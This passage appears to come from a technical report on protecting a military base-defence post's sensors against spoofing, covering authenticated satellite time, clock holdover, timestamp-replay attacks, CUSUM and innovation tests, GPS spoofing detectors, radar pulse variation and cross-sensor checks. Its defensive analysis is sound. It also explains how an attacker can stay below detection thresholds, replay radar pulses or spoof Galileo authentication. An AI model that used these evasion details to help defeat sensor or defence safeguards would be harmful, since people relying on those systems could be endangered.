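### Why the software accepted the old data

The fusion software on the bench matched each image with the scan whose timestamp was closest, provided that

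$$|t_{\text{camera}} - t_{\text{LiDAR}}| \le 0.1 \text{ seconds}.$$

The software paired images and scans by their timestamps, without comparing what they showed. If a scan recorded at 21:04:10.0 carries the timestamp 21:04:10.5, the software can pair it with an image recorded at 21:04:10.5. Their timestamps match, although they were recorded half a second apart.

Authenticating the reference clock would have stopped the bench attack, and authenticating the sensors' messages would have stopped the impostor in the simulation. Neither measure is enough if the attacker controls a sensor's computer. The sensor hardware would then have to sign each recording together with its time and a sequence number, so that the fusion software could reject repeats. The bench attack also left obvious signs, as the clocks ran backwards and the sensors stopped sending for a moment each time.

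Shahriar and colleagues tested a detector that checks whether three consecutive images and scans fit together. They scored it by how well it ranked attacked data above normal data, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.97 on KITTI and 0.99 on nuScenes for constant delays, but only 0.92 and 0.88 for random ones. Those scores are too low to rely on the detector alone. A system that fuses ten image-scan pairs a second makes 864,000 comparisons a day, so even a 0.1% false-alarm rate would produce 864 false alarms a day. A better use for such a detector is to prompt a check of the clocks.

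Comparing two sensors also fails to detect a delay that affects both equally, because their data still agree. Only an outside clock could reveal this kind of delay, which caused BEVFusion's worst result.

The percentages do not apply to the base-defence post. Nobody has tried DEJAVU on a physical vehicle, the recordings have low frame rates, and irregular delays on a real network might make the attack less precise. The post also tracks objects with a Kalman filter, not a neural network. But if the post pairs radar returns with images by timestamp alone, it will accept old data for the same reason.

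### Authenticated satellite signals

Satellite receivers can supply time accurate to well under a microsecond, and two kinds of authenticated signal make that time harder to falsify. One is M-code, the newest encrypted military GPS signal. The first satellite able to transmit it was launched in 2005, but fielding the receivers is taking much longer. The US Army had fielded nearly 4,000 by July 2026 and was ready to field another 2,000 by the end of September, according to Breaking Defense's *Light at the end of M-code’s tunnel?* (2026). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has estimated that US forces could need up to a million.

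Tests on ships and aircraft should finish in fiscal 2027. Among the Army's uncrewed aircraft, only the large Gray Eagle will receive M-code, because smaller drones lack the space and power. DOT&E's *Global Positioning System (GPS) Enterprise*, the Pentagon test office's review for fiscal 2025, notes that the Gray Eagle passes no data to GPS-guided weapons, so its tests cannot show how M-code performs with them. It also reports that delays to the satellites' new control system have kept full M-code out of operational use. A post on land has better prospects than a ship because the Army and Marine Corps plan to fit their ground vehicles with commercially available receivers.

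A Breaking Defense article describes these receivers as jam- and spoof-proof. The RNT Foundation, which campaigns for more resilient navigation, disputes this in *Light at the end of M-code’s tunnel?* (2026), its comment on that article. Jamming remains possible, and an adversary can attack the receiver instead of imitating the satellite. The post therefore also needs a plan for losing M-code.

Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, offers authentication to everyone through a service called OSNMA. The service became operational on 24 July 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*. OSNMA uses the delayed keys described above. A satellite sends navigation data with a check code and publishes the key later. The receiver then uses the key to compute the code itself and compares the two.

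Once a key is public, anyone can forge codes with it, so a receiver must verify that the data arrived before the key was released. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) therefore require the receiver's clock to be within 30 seconds of Galileo time. A receiver that is accurate only to within 330 seconds may use codes whose keys are released five minutes later than usual. A receiver with a larger uncertainty must not use OSNMA.

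OSNMA authenticates the data in the signal, but a receiver calculates position and time from when the signal arrives. An adversary can falsify the result by rebroadcasting genuine signals with a delay, while the data remains valid. *Practical Spoofing Attacks on Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also shows that an attacker can falsify the signals or the receiver's clock and still satisfy the 30-second requirement. The clock used for this check should therefore not get its time from the signal being checked.

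### The local clock and holdover

An adversary may jam or falsify every outside reference, so the post also needs a good clock of its own, which lets it limit the corrections it accepts. A clock whose frequency is accurate to 1 part in 10 billion can gain or lose at most 0.36 microseconds in an hour (3,600 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds). If the satellite receiver indicates an error of 50 microseconds after an hour, the post should keep its own time and raise an alarm. An adversary can stay below the limit by shifting the time slowly, but then needs nearly three hours to move the clock by one microsecond.

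The post relies on the same clock during holdover, the period when it has no outside time reference. With a constant frequency error $y$, the time error after $t$ seconds is $y \times t$. A frequency error of 1 part in 10 billion produces a time error of 1 microsecond after 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours.

| Frequency error | Time to reach 1 microsecond (locating transmitters) | Time to reach 100 milliseconds (pairing images and radar) | Time to reach 30 seconds (OSNMA's limit) |
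|---|---|---|---|
| 1 part in 50,000, as in an inexpensive quartz clock | 0.05 seconds | 83 minutes | 17 days |
| 1 part in 100 million | 100 seconds | 116 days | 95 years |
| 1 part in 10 billion | 2.8 hours | 32 years | Thousands of years |

The long periods in the table are theoretical, because a clock's frequency changes as the clock ages or its temperature varies. Most of the interference events that one firm logged in the Gulf in early March 2026 lasted three to four hours. After four hours, the best clock in the table would be wrong by 1.4 microseconds, so it would become too inaccurate for locating transmitters shortly before the signal returned. A post that must keep locating transmitters through a four-hour event needs a clock accurate to about 7 parts in 100 billion.

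These figures also apply only if the clock was running at the right rate when holdover began. If a false signal had been speeding it up for an hour, the clock could keep running too fast after the signal disappeared. The post should store the rate from a period when all its references agreed and return to it when holdover begins. Someone with physical access can change a quartz clock's frequency by shining a laser on its crystal. Nasrullah and Anwar note that this leaves no digital trace, so the clock needs a locked, opaque case.

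Using several time references makes errors easier to identify. If two disagree, the post cannot tell which one is wrong. With three, it can use the middle value, provided that no single attack affects two of them. For example, one strong jammer nearby could cause both an M-code receiver and a Galileo receiver on the same mast to fail. Time sent from a command centre over fibre-optic cable is a better third reference, unless the centre gets its time from the same satellites under the same interference.

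### Timestamps and their uncertainty

An accurate clock does not help if software applies the timestamp too late. On the DEJAVU bench, the computers timestamped each message when they sent it. If a camera's computer takes 80 milliseconds to compress an image before sending it, the timestamp is 80 milliseconds late. By the stamped time, a target travelling at 300 metres per second has moved 24 metres from where the image shows it. The sensor hardware should record the time when it captures the data, and the signature should cover both the time and the data.

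Every message should also carry an estimate of the uncertainty in its timestamp. During holdover, post 4 might start at 0.1 microseconds and add 0.36 microseconds for every hour without a reference, which gives about 1.5 microseconds after four hours. Post 1 can then stop using post 4's arrival times to locate transmitters but keep using post 4's tracks.

The tracker needs this uncertainty too. For an object moving towards the radar at speed $v$, a time uncertainty $u$ adds a distance uncertainty of $v \times u$, so the total is

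$$\sigma = \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{radar}}^2 + (vu)^2}.$$

The radar in the earlier example had a standard deviation of 20 metres. For a missile at 300 metres per second, a time uncertainty of 0.1 seconds corresponds to a position uncertainty of 30 metres, which raises the total standard deviation to √(20² + 30²), or about 36 metres. If the prediction still has a standard deviation of 10 metres, the gain falls from 0.2 to 0.07, so a badly timed measurement moves the track much less. Averaging many measurements from post 4 would not remove the error, because the same clock error shifts them all in the same direction.

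A compromised post can report a false time with a tiny uncertainty. Other posts should therefore treat that uncertainty as unverified and compare the post's clock with their own.

### Starting without a trusted clock

A post that starts up after months in storage may have lost the time altogether. To get it securely through NTS, the post has to check the time server's certificate, but certificates have start and expiry dates, so checking one requires the time. SIDN's *Security for Network Time Protocol standardised in RFC 8915* lists other security protocols that rely on accurate system time, including TLS. OSNMA also requires the time in advance because of its 30-second requirement.

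If an adversary sets the post's clock back two years, the post may accept a certificate that has since expired and whose key has leaked. If he sets it forward, the post may reject every valid certificate and lose contact with the other posts.

The post can break the circle by establishing an approximate time first and a precise one later:

1. Read a battery-powered clock, and reject any time earlier than the date of the newest signed software or the last time that the post securely recorded.
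2. Ask a time server whose public key the developers installed in advance. The post accepts this key for start-up without checking an expiry date.
3. If the battery clock has failed and no server answers, have two members of staff enter the date and time from a watch. This is easily accurate enough for certificates and for OSNMA's 30-second limit.
4. Use the approximate time to check certificates and obtain the current list of revoked keys. If the list includes the key from step 2, discard the time that it authenticated and start again from another source.
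5. Synchronise the precise clock with several references, and begin locating transmitters only when its uncertainty is below a microsecond.

Until the last step succeeds, the post can still show the officer what its own sensors detect. It should mark the times of its tracks as uncertain so that the other posts do not combine them with well-timed measurements.

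## Monitoring the health of each sensor

The base-defence post can now verify its software, its classifier and its time, but its sensors still accept whatever energy reaches them. The first place to look for a false signal is the output of the sensor that received it. The post can compare a radar's noise with its usual level, check that a camera delivers its fixed number of frames a second, and flag any quadcopter track that jumps 300 metres between two scans, which no quadcopter can do. These checks take little computation and need no data from other sensors or posts. They detect faults and jamming well, but are much less effective against an adversary who imitates a healthy sensor.

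### What to measure

The noise floor is the energy a receiver picks up when there is no echo or transmission. A radar can measure it by listening briefly without transmitting. Echo strength falls with the fourth power of distance, so a 16-fold rise in noise halves the range at which the radar can detect a given drone. The display should show the reduced range, because otherwise the officer may see an empty screen and assume there are no drones in the area.

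The fourth-power rule can also be used to test individual tracks. A drone that closes from 2,000 metres to 1,000 should return about 16 times as much energy, although the echo fluctuates as the drone turns. False echoes sent at constant power from a fixed spot will not grow this way, but a more capable transmitter can adjust its power to match the expected increase.

To check the radar's calibration, staff can put a metal reflector at a surveyed distance, say 600 metres. If the radar places it at 630, the other distances it reports are probably wrong too. The camera can check its aim against a fixed landmark. A built-in test feeds a known signal into the receiver and checks the output. This reveals failed electronics but not false echoes, because healthy electronics process a false echo just as they would a real one.

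Gaps in the frame numbers show when a camera is dropping images. A frozen camera is easier to miss, since it may still deliver 30 frames a second. Noise in a working camera changes every image slightly, so a run of identical raw frames means the camera has frozen or somebody is replaying an image.

The monitor can also check for impossible motion. An object that goes from 20 to 80 metres per second in one second has accelerated at about six times gravity. The monitor should flag such a track rather than delete it, because the object may be a missile that the classifier has mislabelled as a quadcopter.

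### Broken, jammed or deceived

| | Broken | Jammed | Deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise floor | Normal, or missing altogether | High | Often normal |
| Real signals | Fade over weeks, or stop | Weak compared with the noise | Normal, or overpowered by slightly stronger false ones |
| Built-in test | Usually fails | Usually passes | Passes |
| Measurements | Frozen, erratic or offset | Missing or very noisy | Smooth and plausible |
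| First response | Take the sensor out of use, then repair or recalibrate it | Show the lost coverage, change frequency, look for the jammer | Stop using the measurements, return to the last trusted estimate, keep the recordings |

Jamming is the easiest of these to notice. In Help Net Security's *Researchers develop tool to expose GPS signal spoofing in transit networks* (2026), Austin Albright, who leads research on the problem at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, says a delivery disappears from the map when its GPS signal is jammed, which at least alerts people to a problem. He considers spoofing worse because the delivery seems to be travelling normally, so nobody looks for it.

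A wrong diagnosis can make things worse. If staff mistake a spoofed satellite receiver for a broken one and restart it, it may lock straight onto the stronger false signal. They may also waste hours searching for a nonexistent transmitter when the receiver is actually broken.

Faults can look much like attacks. *UAV-SEAD* (2026) collects 1,396 real drone flights, some normal and some with naturally occurring faults. It sorts the faults into mechanical and electrical problems and errors in external position, global position and altitude. Developers can use such flights to check whether a spoofing detector mistakes ordinary faults for attacks. The recordings total just over 52 hours, so the average flight lasts a little over two minutes, which is too short to show a fault that develops over an hour.

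### The innovation test

A tracker already predicts every measurement, so it can test a sensor by asking whether the innovations are as small as they should be. With one variable, the test divides the innovation by its expected standard deviation. With several, it calculates

$$d^2 = \nu^{\mathsf T} S^{-1} \nu,$$

where $\nu$ is the innovation and $S$ its expected covariance, a table of how much each part of the innovation should vary and how the parts vary together. $S$ combines the uncertainty of the prediction with that of the sensor.

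The radar in the earlier example had an expected standard deviation of about 22 metres in distance (a variance of 500). Suppose its standard deviation across the line of sight is 40 metres (a variance of 1,600) and the two errors are unrelated. An innovation of −20 metres in distance and 60 metres across gives

$$d^2 = \frac{20^2}{500} + \frac{60^2}{1600} = 0.8 + 2.25 = 3.05.$$

If errors are normally distributed in two dimensions, the chance that a healthy sensor's $d^2$ exceeds a limit $L$ is $e^{-L/2}$. For a 1% chance, the limit is −2 ln 0.01 = 9.21, and this measurement is well below it. If the distance had been off by 60 metres instead of 20, $d^2$ would be 9.45 and the measurement would fail the test.

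At 10 updates a second, a healthy sensor fails the 1% test by chance about every 10 seconds, or 8,640 times a day. A single failure is therefore reason to ignore that measurement, but not to alert an operator.

The test result depends heavily on $S$. If the real errors are 1.5 times as large as the developers assumed, a healthy sensor trips the test on 13% of updates. If the developers avoid this by doubling the assumed standard deviations, false alarms practically disappear, but an adversary can then shift each measurement twice as far without tripping the test.

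Ghods and Doostmohammadian (2025), in *Resilient Consensus-Based Target Tracking under False Data Injection Attacks in Multi-Agent Networks*, exclude measurements that exceed a time-varying limit from the estimate. The limit rises when the tracker's own error bound grows or when neighbouring trackers disagree. Their tracker also caps the influence of large innovations, so one that is five times the cap counts only a fifth as much. In simulations with half the trackers compromised, adding the rejection test to the cap reduced the mean squared error by about 65%. The method suits attacks that appear as sharp anomalies, which Ghods and Doostmohammadian consider typical, but a gradual attack can stay below both the cap and the limit.

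### Adding up small deviations

Suppose a false signal shifts every innovation by half a standard deviation. A two-sided 1% test on one variable raises an alarm when the innovation is more than 2.58 standard deviations from zero. With the shift, a normal error triggers the alarm if it exceeds 2.08 or falls below −3.08 standard deviations, which happens about 2% of the time. The operator now gets about two alarms per 100 samples instead of one, and would need a long record to notice the change.

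CUSUM, a cumulative-sum test, keeps a running total of small deviations. If $z_n$ is the latest innovation divided by its standard deviation, the total is

$$C_n = \max(0,\; C_{n-1} + z_n - 0.25),$$

and the monitor raises an alarm when $C_n$ exceeds 8. The 0.25 is the reference value, half the shift that the test is looking for. With a healthy sensor, each sample lowers the total by 0.25 on average, and the total keeps returning to zero. With the half-deviation shift, each sample raises it by 0.25 on average. The alarm then comes after about 29 samples, against about 740 samples between false alarms.

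A higher threshold slows detection slightly but greatly reduces false alarms. The times below assume 10 samples a second and come from a standard approximation.

| Threshold | Average time to detect the shift | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.9 seconds | 74 seconds |
| 16 | 6 seconds | 71 minutes |
| 24 | 9 seconds | 2.7 days |

This version of the test detects only upward shifts. A second total, with the sign of $z_n$ reversed, detects downward shifts but doubles the number of false alarms.

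These figures are for errors that are normally distributed and independent from one sample to the next. Real errors are often correlated, because wind, heat and reflections from buildings can push many consecutive measurements in the same direction. If each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, a threshold of 24 gives a false alarm every two or three minutes instead of every 2.7 days. Developers should therefore set the threshold from weeks of recordings at the site rather than from a table.

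The tracker's own updates can also mask a false signal. If the signal shifts an object's measured position by 50 metres and then holds that offset, the tracker gradually moves its estimate by 50 metres too. The innovations then return to normal, although the track is still wrong.

### An attacker who knows the threshold

An attacker who controls the whole measurement and can work out the tracker's prediction could hold every innovation at a quarter of a standard deviation, and the total would stay at zero. For the radar in the example, that innovation is 5.6 metres, which moves the track 1.1 metres per scan at a gain of 0.2. With a scan every two seconds, the track could be off by 2 kilometres after an hour.

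Such measurements would match the predictions too closely. In two dimensions, $d^2$ averages 2 for a healthy sensor, and over 50 independent updates the average should usually lie between 1.4 and 2.6. If the innovations never exceed a quarter of a standard deviation, the average falls close to zero. A monitor should therefore have a lower limit on the average as well as an upper one.

The attacker can pass this test by adding realistic noise, but the noise will occasionally set off the cumulative test. With a threshold of 8, a shift of only a tenth of a standard deviation raises the alarm rate from one every 740 samples to about one every 260. The monitor should count alarms over hours and days, since a lasting change in the rate is evidence that no single alarm provides.

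An attacker who knows the detection threshold must still limit how fast he proceeds to stay below it. Francos, Garces and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems*, studied this trade-off in a simulated taxi fleet whose hostile members reported false positions. Keeping the false positions close to the true ones made the hostile taxis harder to detect but also limited which jobs they could attract. Small deviations still disrupted the service and were difficult to detect from position data alone. Their monitor therefore also tracked behaviour, such as whether a taxi collected its assigned passengers. A base could similarly check whether its patrol drones return with pictures of the places they report having visited.

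Another approach is to add a detector that works differently from the tracker. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using TimesFM, a Google model trained on billions of data points from many fields, which forecasts a series from its history alone. The attacker then has to produce a signal that fits both the tracker's model of the equipment and a forecast made without such a model. However, TimesFM forecasts each series separately, so it could miss a false signal whose speed and heading are plausible individually but not in combination.

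### False position fixes

The post can check its satellite receiver against a surveyed position, but the base's vehicles and drones have no such reference. Most drones do carry an inertial unit, which measures acceleration and rotation without any outside signal, so its readings can be compared with the satellite receiver's. *Towards Resilient UAV* (2019) describes this comparison in two equations. The satellite reading is the drone's position plus noise plus any offset the attacker adds, while the inertial reading is the change in position plus noise. A false signal affects only the satellite reading, so the two stop matching.

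Unfortunately, inertial errors grow quickly. A constant error $b$ in measured acceleration causes a position error of

$$\tfrac{1}{2} b t^2$$

after $t$ seconds. With $b$ = 0.01 metres per second squared, the error is half a metre after 10 seconds, 18 metres after a minute and 1.8 kilometres after 10 minutes. The inertial unit will expose a sudden jump of 50 metres, but it can't settle a disagreement that has built up over 10 minutes. Many navigation filters also use satellite fixes to correct the inertial unit, so a slow false signal can corrupt the reference as well.

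Shorter movements can also reveal spoofing. When a gust jolts the drone, the accelerometer and the true satellite signal should both show the jolt, which an attacker on the ground cannot easily reproduce in time. *Accelerometer Aided GNSS Spoofing Detection Using Wavelet Based Time-Frequency Analysis* (2026), from Virginia Tech, reports that earlier methods, which applied statistical tests to the two sets of accelerations, had limited sensitivity. It instead compares them using wavelets, which separate slow movements from fast ones and show when each occurred.

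*Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones* (Harrison, 2026) describes a detector that uses no satellite data. Jinoh Kim and colleagues at East Texas A&M University looked instead at how fast a drone moves, in what direction and for how long. They used a public collection of 96 real flights, 42 of them normal and 54 under controlled spoofing, with either one false location or false coordinates that changed over time. They kept 22 whole flights for testing and compared eight models. The best models had learned general patterns from other time series before the team trained a separate classifier on flight records. One of these, Chronos, scored 97.5% on a measure that balances missed attacks against false alerts, using only 10 consecutive readings.

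Readings from one flight closely resemble each other, so holding out whole flights makes this a fairer test than many. But the test used only 22 flights, of which about 12 were spoofed if the mix matched the full collection. Harrison gives no separate score for the changing coordinates, which matter most for slow deception, and the team has not yet run the detector in flight. *Trajectory-Driven Intelligent System for UAV Location Integrity Checks* (Shin, 2025), an earlier thesis from the same group, reported up to 98.9% with false positives below 1%. At one decision a second, a 1% rate would still mean 36 false alarms an hour.

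*Detecting Stealthy GPS Spoofing Attack Against UAVs Using Onboard Sensors* (Finn, Jia and colleagues, 2024) examined slow GPS drift. Eight of the nine earlier studies it compared had used only simple attacks, such as random false positions. Finn and colleagues simulated 360 flights, two-thirds of them with an offset that grew in steps small enough to avoid alarms from the drone's navigation filter. Their detector combined 30 features from the satellite receiver, inertial unit, magnetometer and barometer, and classified half-second windows with up to 98.7% accuracy.

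The result is encouraging because it suggests that several sensors together contain traces of an attack that the filter's test misses. But every simulated attack pushed the drone sideways, so the detector may have learned to recognize that direction. The study doesn't mention keeping whole flights together when splitting the data 60-20-20, so windows from one flight may have ended up in both training and testing. If the 1.3% error rate was the same for normal and attacked windows, a normal flight would have a false alarm about every 38 seconds.

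High scores are common in this field. Inderscience's *Research pick* (2026) reports a peak of 99.71%, the best of several results, for another detector of sudden and slow sensor attacks, on a measure like the one used for Chronos. Such scores may not hold when the attack changes. EIN Presswire's *Teaching AI the laws of navigation* (2026), a press release on work at China's National University of Defense Technology, reports that learned detectors can fall to about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, in situations absent from their training.

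The Chinese researchers built a physical rule into their detector's training. A satellite sends a repeating code on a carrier wave, and a receiver can measure changes in distance from either. The two measurements nearly agree for real signals but often differ for false ones. The detector averaged more than 98% accuracy in familiar situations. For ten unfamiliar ones, the release describes a figure of about 92% once as accuracy and once as the share of accuracy retained. If the second description is right, the lowest accuracy is about 91%. The traditional detector that applies the same rule without learning did worst of the methods compared. False signals would also satisfy the rule if the attacker kept the code and carrier consistent.

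Direction is harder to imitate because real satellites are spread across the sky, whereas one transmitter sends all its false signals from one place. A receiver with several antennas can measure the directions the signals come from. The post's mast has room for these antennas, but small drones have less room. The Oak Ridge detector is portable and works in motion, even when the false and true signals are equally strong, but Help Net Security gives no error rates.

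### Varying what the sensor sends

Unlike satellite receivers, radars and laser rangefinders can compare the signals they receive with the ones they transmitted. A radar that changes its pulses unpredictably can reject returns that do not match.

Suppose a radar divides each pulse into 32 segments and randomly chooses whether to invert the wave in each one. The receiver compares each return with the pattern just sent and allows up to four mismatches for noise. An adversary who guesses the pattern has about one chance in 100,000 of passing this check.

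An adversary can avoid guessing by recording each pulse and sending it back, as the equipment RAND discussed does. The copy matches, but he can send it only after the pulse has reached him. Every microsecond of extra delay adds 150 metres, so the false drone appears farther away than his transmitter. If all pulses were alike, he could use a copy of the previous pulse to place a false drone closer to the post than his transmitter. When the pattern changes with every pulse, the old copy no longer matches. A transmitter on the ground 3 kilometres away therefore cannot create a false drone at 1 kilometre, although a real drone carrying the equipment can still create false ones behind it.

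The radar can also skip pulses at random. If a return appears at the usual moment after a skipped pulse, it is false. At 1,000 pulses a second, skipping one in 20 provides 50 tests a second and reduces the transmitted energy by 5%. These tests expose a transmitter that runs on a schedule, but not one that responds only to pulses it receives.

Varying a radar's pulses makes slow drones harder to detect. Radars separate a drone from trees and buildings by comparing successive pulses, and this works best when the pulses are identical. A compromise is to change the pattern only between bursts of, say, 64 pulses, but an adversary who copies the first pulse of a burst then knows the other 63. The post could use identical pulses for normal search and briefly vary every pulse to test a suspicious track.

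Tests on recorded data cannot measure how well varying a radar's emissions protects against spoofing. Le and Le (2025), in *SpoofTrackBench*, added simulated drifting, ghost and mirror detections to data from a real radar and measured how far two kinds of tracker strayed from the truth. This is useful for choosing a tracker, but the radar had already sent its pulses, so they could not be varied. Testing varied emissions requires a live radar and a transmitter that sends it deceptive signals.

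Cameras and passive radio receivers transmit nothing, so they cannot check for spoofing by varying their own signal. Satellite receivers also only listen, and have to rely on the satellites to authenticate their signals. A suspicious image or radio bearing has to be checked against a second sensor of a different kind.

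## Comparing sensors of different kinds

A cross-modal consistency check tests whether different kinds of sensors report compatible information about the same object. For example, an adversary's transmitter can create a convincing false echo on the base-defence post's radar, but it doesn't create a warm object for the infrared camera to detect. The check can catch an attack on one sensor if the other sensors could have detected the object and the attack has not falsified their readings too.

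### How the check works

The software takes each track through four steps:

1. Align the measurements in time and space. The software moves the radar position forward to the moment of the image and converts it into a direction for the camera.
2. Decide whether each sensor should have detected the object, given its distance, the weather and anything in the way.
3. Compare position, speed, size, heat and radio emissions.
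4. Combine the results into a score.

The first step also has to allow for the radar's uncertainty, which in the earlier example is a standard deviation of 40 metres across the line of sight. At one kilometre, a camera with a two-degree field of view covers only 35 metres, so one image centred on the radar's measurement would contain the drone about a third of the time. To cover two standard deviations on either side, the camera needs about five images side by side, and until it has taken them all, an empty image is only weak evidence that no drone is there.

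In the second step, "could not see it" and "looked and saw nothing" have to count as different evidence. Let $P_D$ be the chance that a sensor reports an object when a drone is there, and $P_F$ the chance that it reports one when no drone is there. If the sensor reports nothing, the odds that the drone is real change by a factor of

$$R = \frac{1 - P_D}{1 - P_F}.$$

Suppose that on a clear night the camera would find the drone 90% of the time and report a false object 2% of the time. An empty search then multiplies the odds that the drone is there by 0.1/0.98, or about 0.10. In fog, the probability of detection, $P_D$, might fall to 5%, making the factor 0.97, so an empty search would barely change the odds. If the drone's reported position is behind a hangar, the camera cannot see it, and the software should leave the camera out of the score.

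Size is a useful comparison in the third step because measuring it requires two sensors. An object 22 pixels wide in this camera's image is 40 centimetres across if the radar measures its distance as one kilometre, but 1.2 metres across if the radar measures three. Speed is harder to compare because radar measures how fast an object approaches, while a camera mostly measures how fast it moves sideways. The software therefore needs several seconds of data from each.

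For distance, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, suggest dividing the disagreement by the two sensors' combined uncertainty:

$$e = \frac{|d_{\text{camera}} - d_{\text{radar}}|}{\sigma_{\text{camera}} + \sigma_{\text{radar}}}.$$

If the camera estimates 700 metres with an uncertainty of 100 metres, and the radar estimates 1,000 metres with an uncertainty of 20, then $e$ is 300/120 = 2.5. Zhou and colleagues proposed this idea but did not test it, so the post's developers would have to find a suitable limit from their own recordings.

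The comparison should use each sensor's own measurements. If the tracker has already blended the camera's bearing into the track, that bearing will match the track partly because the track already includes it.

### A radar track with no heat and no radio signal

Suppose the radar has a confirmed track one kilometre away, closing at 20 metres per second. The infrared camera has scanned the whole area and found no heat source, and the radio receiver has picked up nothing. Based on past tracks at this site, the developers estimate odds of 4 to 1 that such a track is a real drone.

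Radio silence is weak evidence that no drone is present, because some drones fly a programmed route without transmitting. If half of the drones near the base transmit and the receiver detects 90% of those, $P_D$ is 45%. With a 5% chance of a false detection, silence multiplies the odds that a drone is present by 0.55/0.95, or 0.58.

| Evidence so far | Odds on a clear night | Odds in fog |
|---|---|---|
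| Radar track | 4 | 4 |
| No heat source | 0.41 | 3.9 |
| No radio emissions | 0.24 | 2.2 |
| Chance that the drone is real | 19% | 69% |

The three sensors gave the same readings in both columns, but the track is probably false on the clear night and probably real in fog.

The answer also depends on how well the developers know their camera's detection rate, $P_D$. Battery-powered drones can run fairly cool. If the camera detects them only 40% of the time on a clear night, the chance that the drone is real rises from 19% to 59%. The developers should measure $P_D$ by flying their own drones past the post at different distances and in different weather. They should also not count 30 empty images from the same second as 30 separate pieces of evidence, since whatever hid the drone in one image probably hid it in the rest.

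An adversary who knows about the check could send a cool drone on a programmed route, which would produce the same readings as a false echo. The post should therefore keep the track and gather better evidence. The radar can vary its pulses to test the echo. The camera can also take another image 25 seconds later, when a real drone would be 500 metres away and appear twice as wide. That leaves another 25 seconds before the drone arrives. A radar at another post may cover the same patch of sky from a different angle.

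A disagreement between two sensors does not show which one is wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing each sensor's reading with a prediction based on the previous few moments and suspecting the sensor that departs from it. This would help with a sudden change, but a slow deception could corrupt the prediction as well.

### Fusion inside one neural network

Many modern systems feed camera and radar data into a single neural network that outputs detections. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) distinguishes early fusion, which combines raw or lightly processed data before detection, from late fusion, which matches the finished detections of separate systems. Some networks combine the data at a stage in between.

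A network that receives both camera and radar data may not check one against the other. Training rewards it for correct answers on ordinary data, so if the camera alone usually gives the correct answer, the network can learn to rely on the camera and largely ignore the radar.

Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in five camera-radar systems for cars. They altered either the images or the radar data in public driving recordings and measured the loss of accuracy. The two object detectors lost 14% and 20% of their accuracy at the mildest setting of one kind of motion blur, and both lost about 25% at the strongest. The average error of one of the systems that estimate distance more than tripled at the mildest setting.

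False radar data had much less effect. Adding false points equal to half the number of real ones reduced the detectors' accuracy by only 2% and 7%, and removing 70% of the real points reduced it by about 3%. This is because detectors of this kind often find possible objects in the image first and then keep only the radar points that match them. Doing so discards false points, but it might also discard genuine echoes from an object the camera missed, which could be the drone in the fog at the post.

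Networks with the same inputs can rely on different sensors. *AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) inserted a simulated traffic cone into driving recordings and altered its colours and shape to hide it from detectors that combine camera images with laser scans from LiDAR. Altering only the images reduced one detector's average confidence in the cone from 0.54 to 0.05, even though the laser scans still showed an ordinary cone, but reduced a second detector's only from 0.44 to 0.37. Altering only the laser scans affected the second detector more, reducing its confidence to 0.24 and the first's to 0.37. Shahriar and colleagues found similar differences when they delayed the sensor data.

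A buyer would not discover any of this by measuring accuracy on ordinary data. A simple acceptance test is to replace one input at a time with blank, blurred or outdated data and record how the output changes.

### Separate detectors and weak targets

With separate detectors, the radar software and the image software each produce a result without the other's data, and a third program compares the results. If they differ, the post can show the officer both, whereas a single network that combines both kinds of data may give only its final answer.

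The disadvantage is that some sensors may miss a faint drone. Suppose that the radar detects a small drone 80% of the time, the camera 60% and the radio receiver 45%. Suppose also that an attack on any one sensor succeeds 10% of the time, and that all these events are independent.

| Rule for accepting an object | Real drone accepted | False object accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor reports it | 96% | 27% |
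| Two of the three report it | 68% | 2.8% |
| All three report it | 22% | 0.1% |

Requiring two sensors cuts the number of accepted false objects by about nine-tenths, but the post then rejects nearly a third of real drones. Requiring all three makes the post miss almost all drones of this kind. A strict rule would also help an adversary hide a drone, because he would have to defeat only one sensor.

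Separate detectors can also lose evidence that a single network would use. A faint echo and a faint warm spot in the same direction may be convincing together, but if each falls below its own detector's threshold, the comparison program receives neither. Developers can reduce this loss by passing on weak detections with their scores. They can also run a fused network to find faint objects and use the separate detectors to check them. A track that only one sensor supports should stay on the display, marked as unconfirmed.

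### Common causes of failure

The percentages for false objects in that table assume that the sensors fail independently. Under that assumption, an attack that fools each of two channels 10% of the time fools both 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time.

A common-cause failure is one fault or attack that defeats several supposedly independent safeguards. Let $p$ be each channel's failure rate and $\beta$ the share of failures with a common cause. The chance that both channels fail is then approximately

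$$P = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2.$$

If two channels each fail 10% of the time and a fifth of those failures have a common cause, both fail together 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.08² = 2.6% of the time, more than two and a half times the 1% expected if they were independent. Over three-quarters of that 2.6% comes from the common cause, and adding sensors with the same weakness does not reduce that part. A third such channel would lower the total only to about 2.1%, whereas three independent channels would all fail together 0.1% of the time.

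| What the channels share | How it defeats them together | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| One clock | Images and radar returns are late by the same amount, so they still agree | Compare with an outside clock |
| One training set | A dishonest labeller marks quadcopters as birds for both classifiers | Use different data and labellers for each sensor |
| One processor | An intruder or a hardware fault alters both outputs | Run the detectors on separate computers |
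| Cueing | The camera looks only where the radar points, so it misses whatever the radar misses | Let the camera search by itself part of the time |
| One physical decoy | A single object supplies the expected echo, heat and radio signal | Look for differences in movement or detailed shape |

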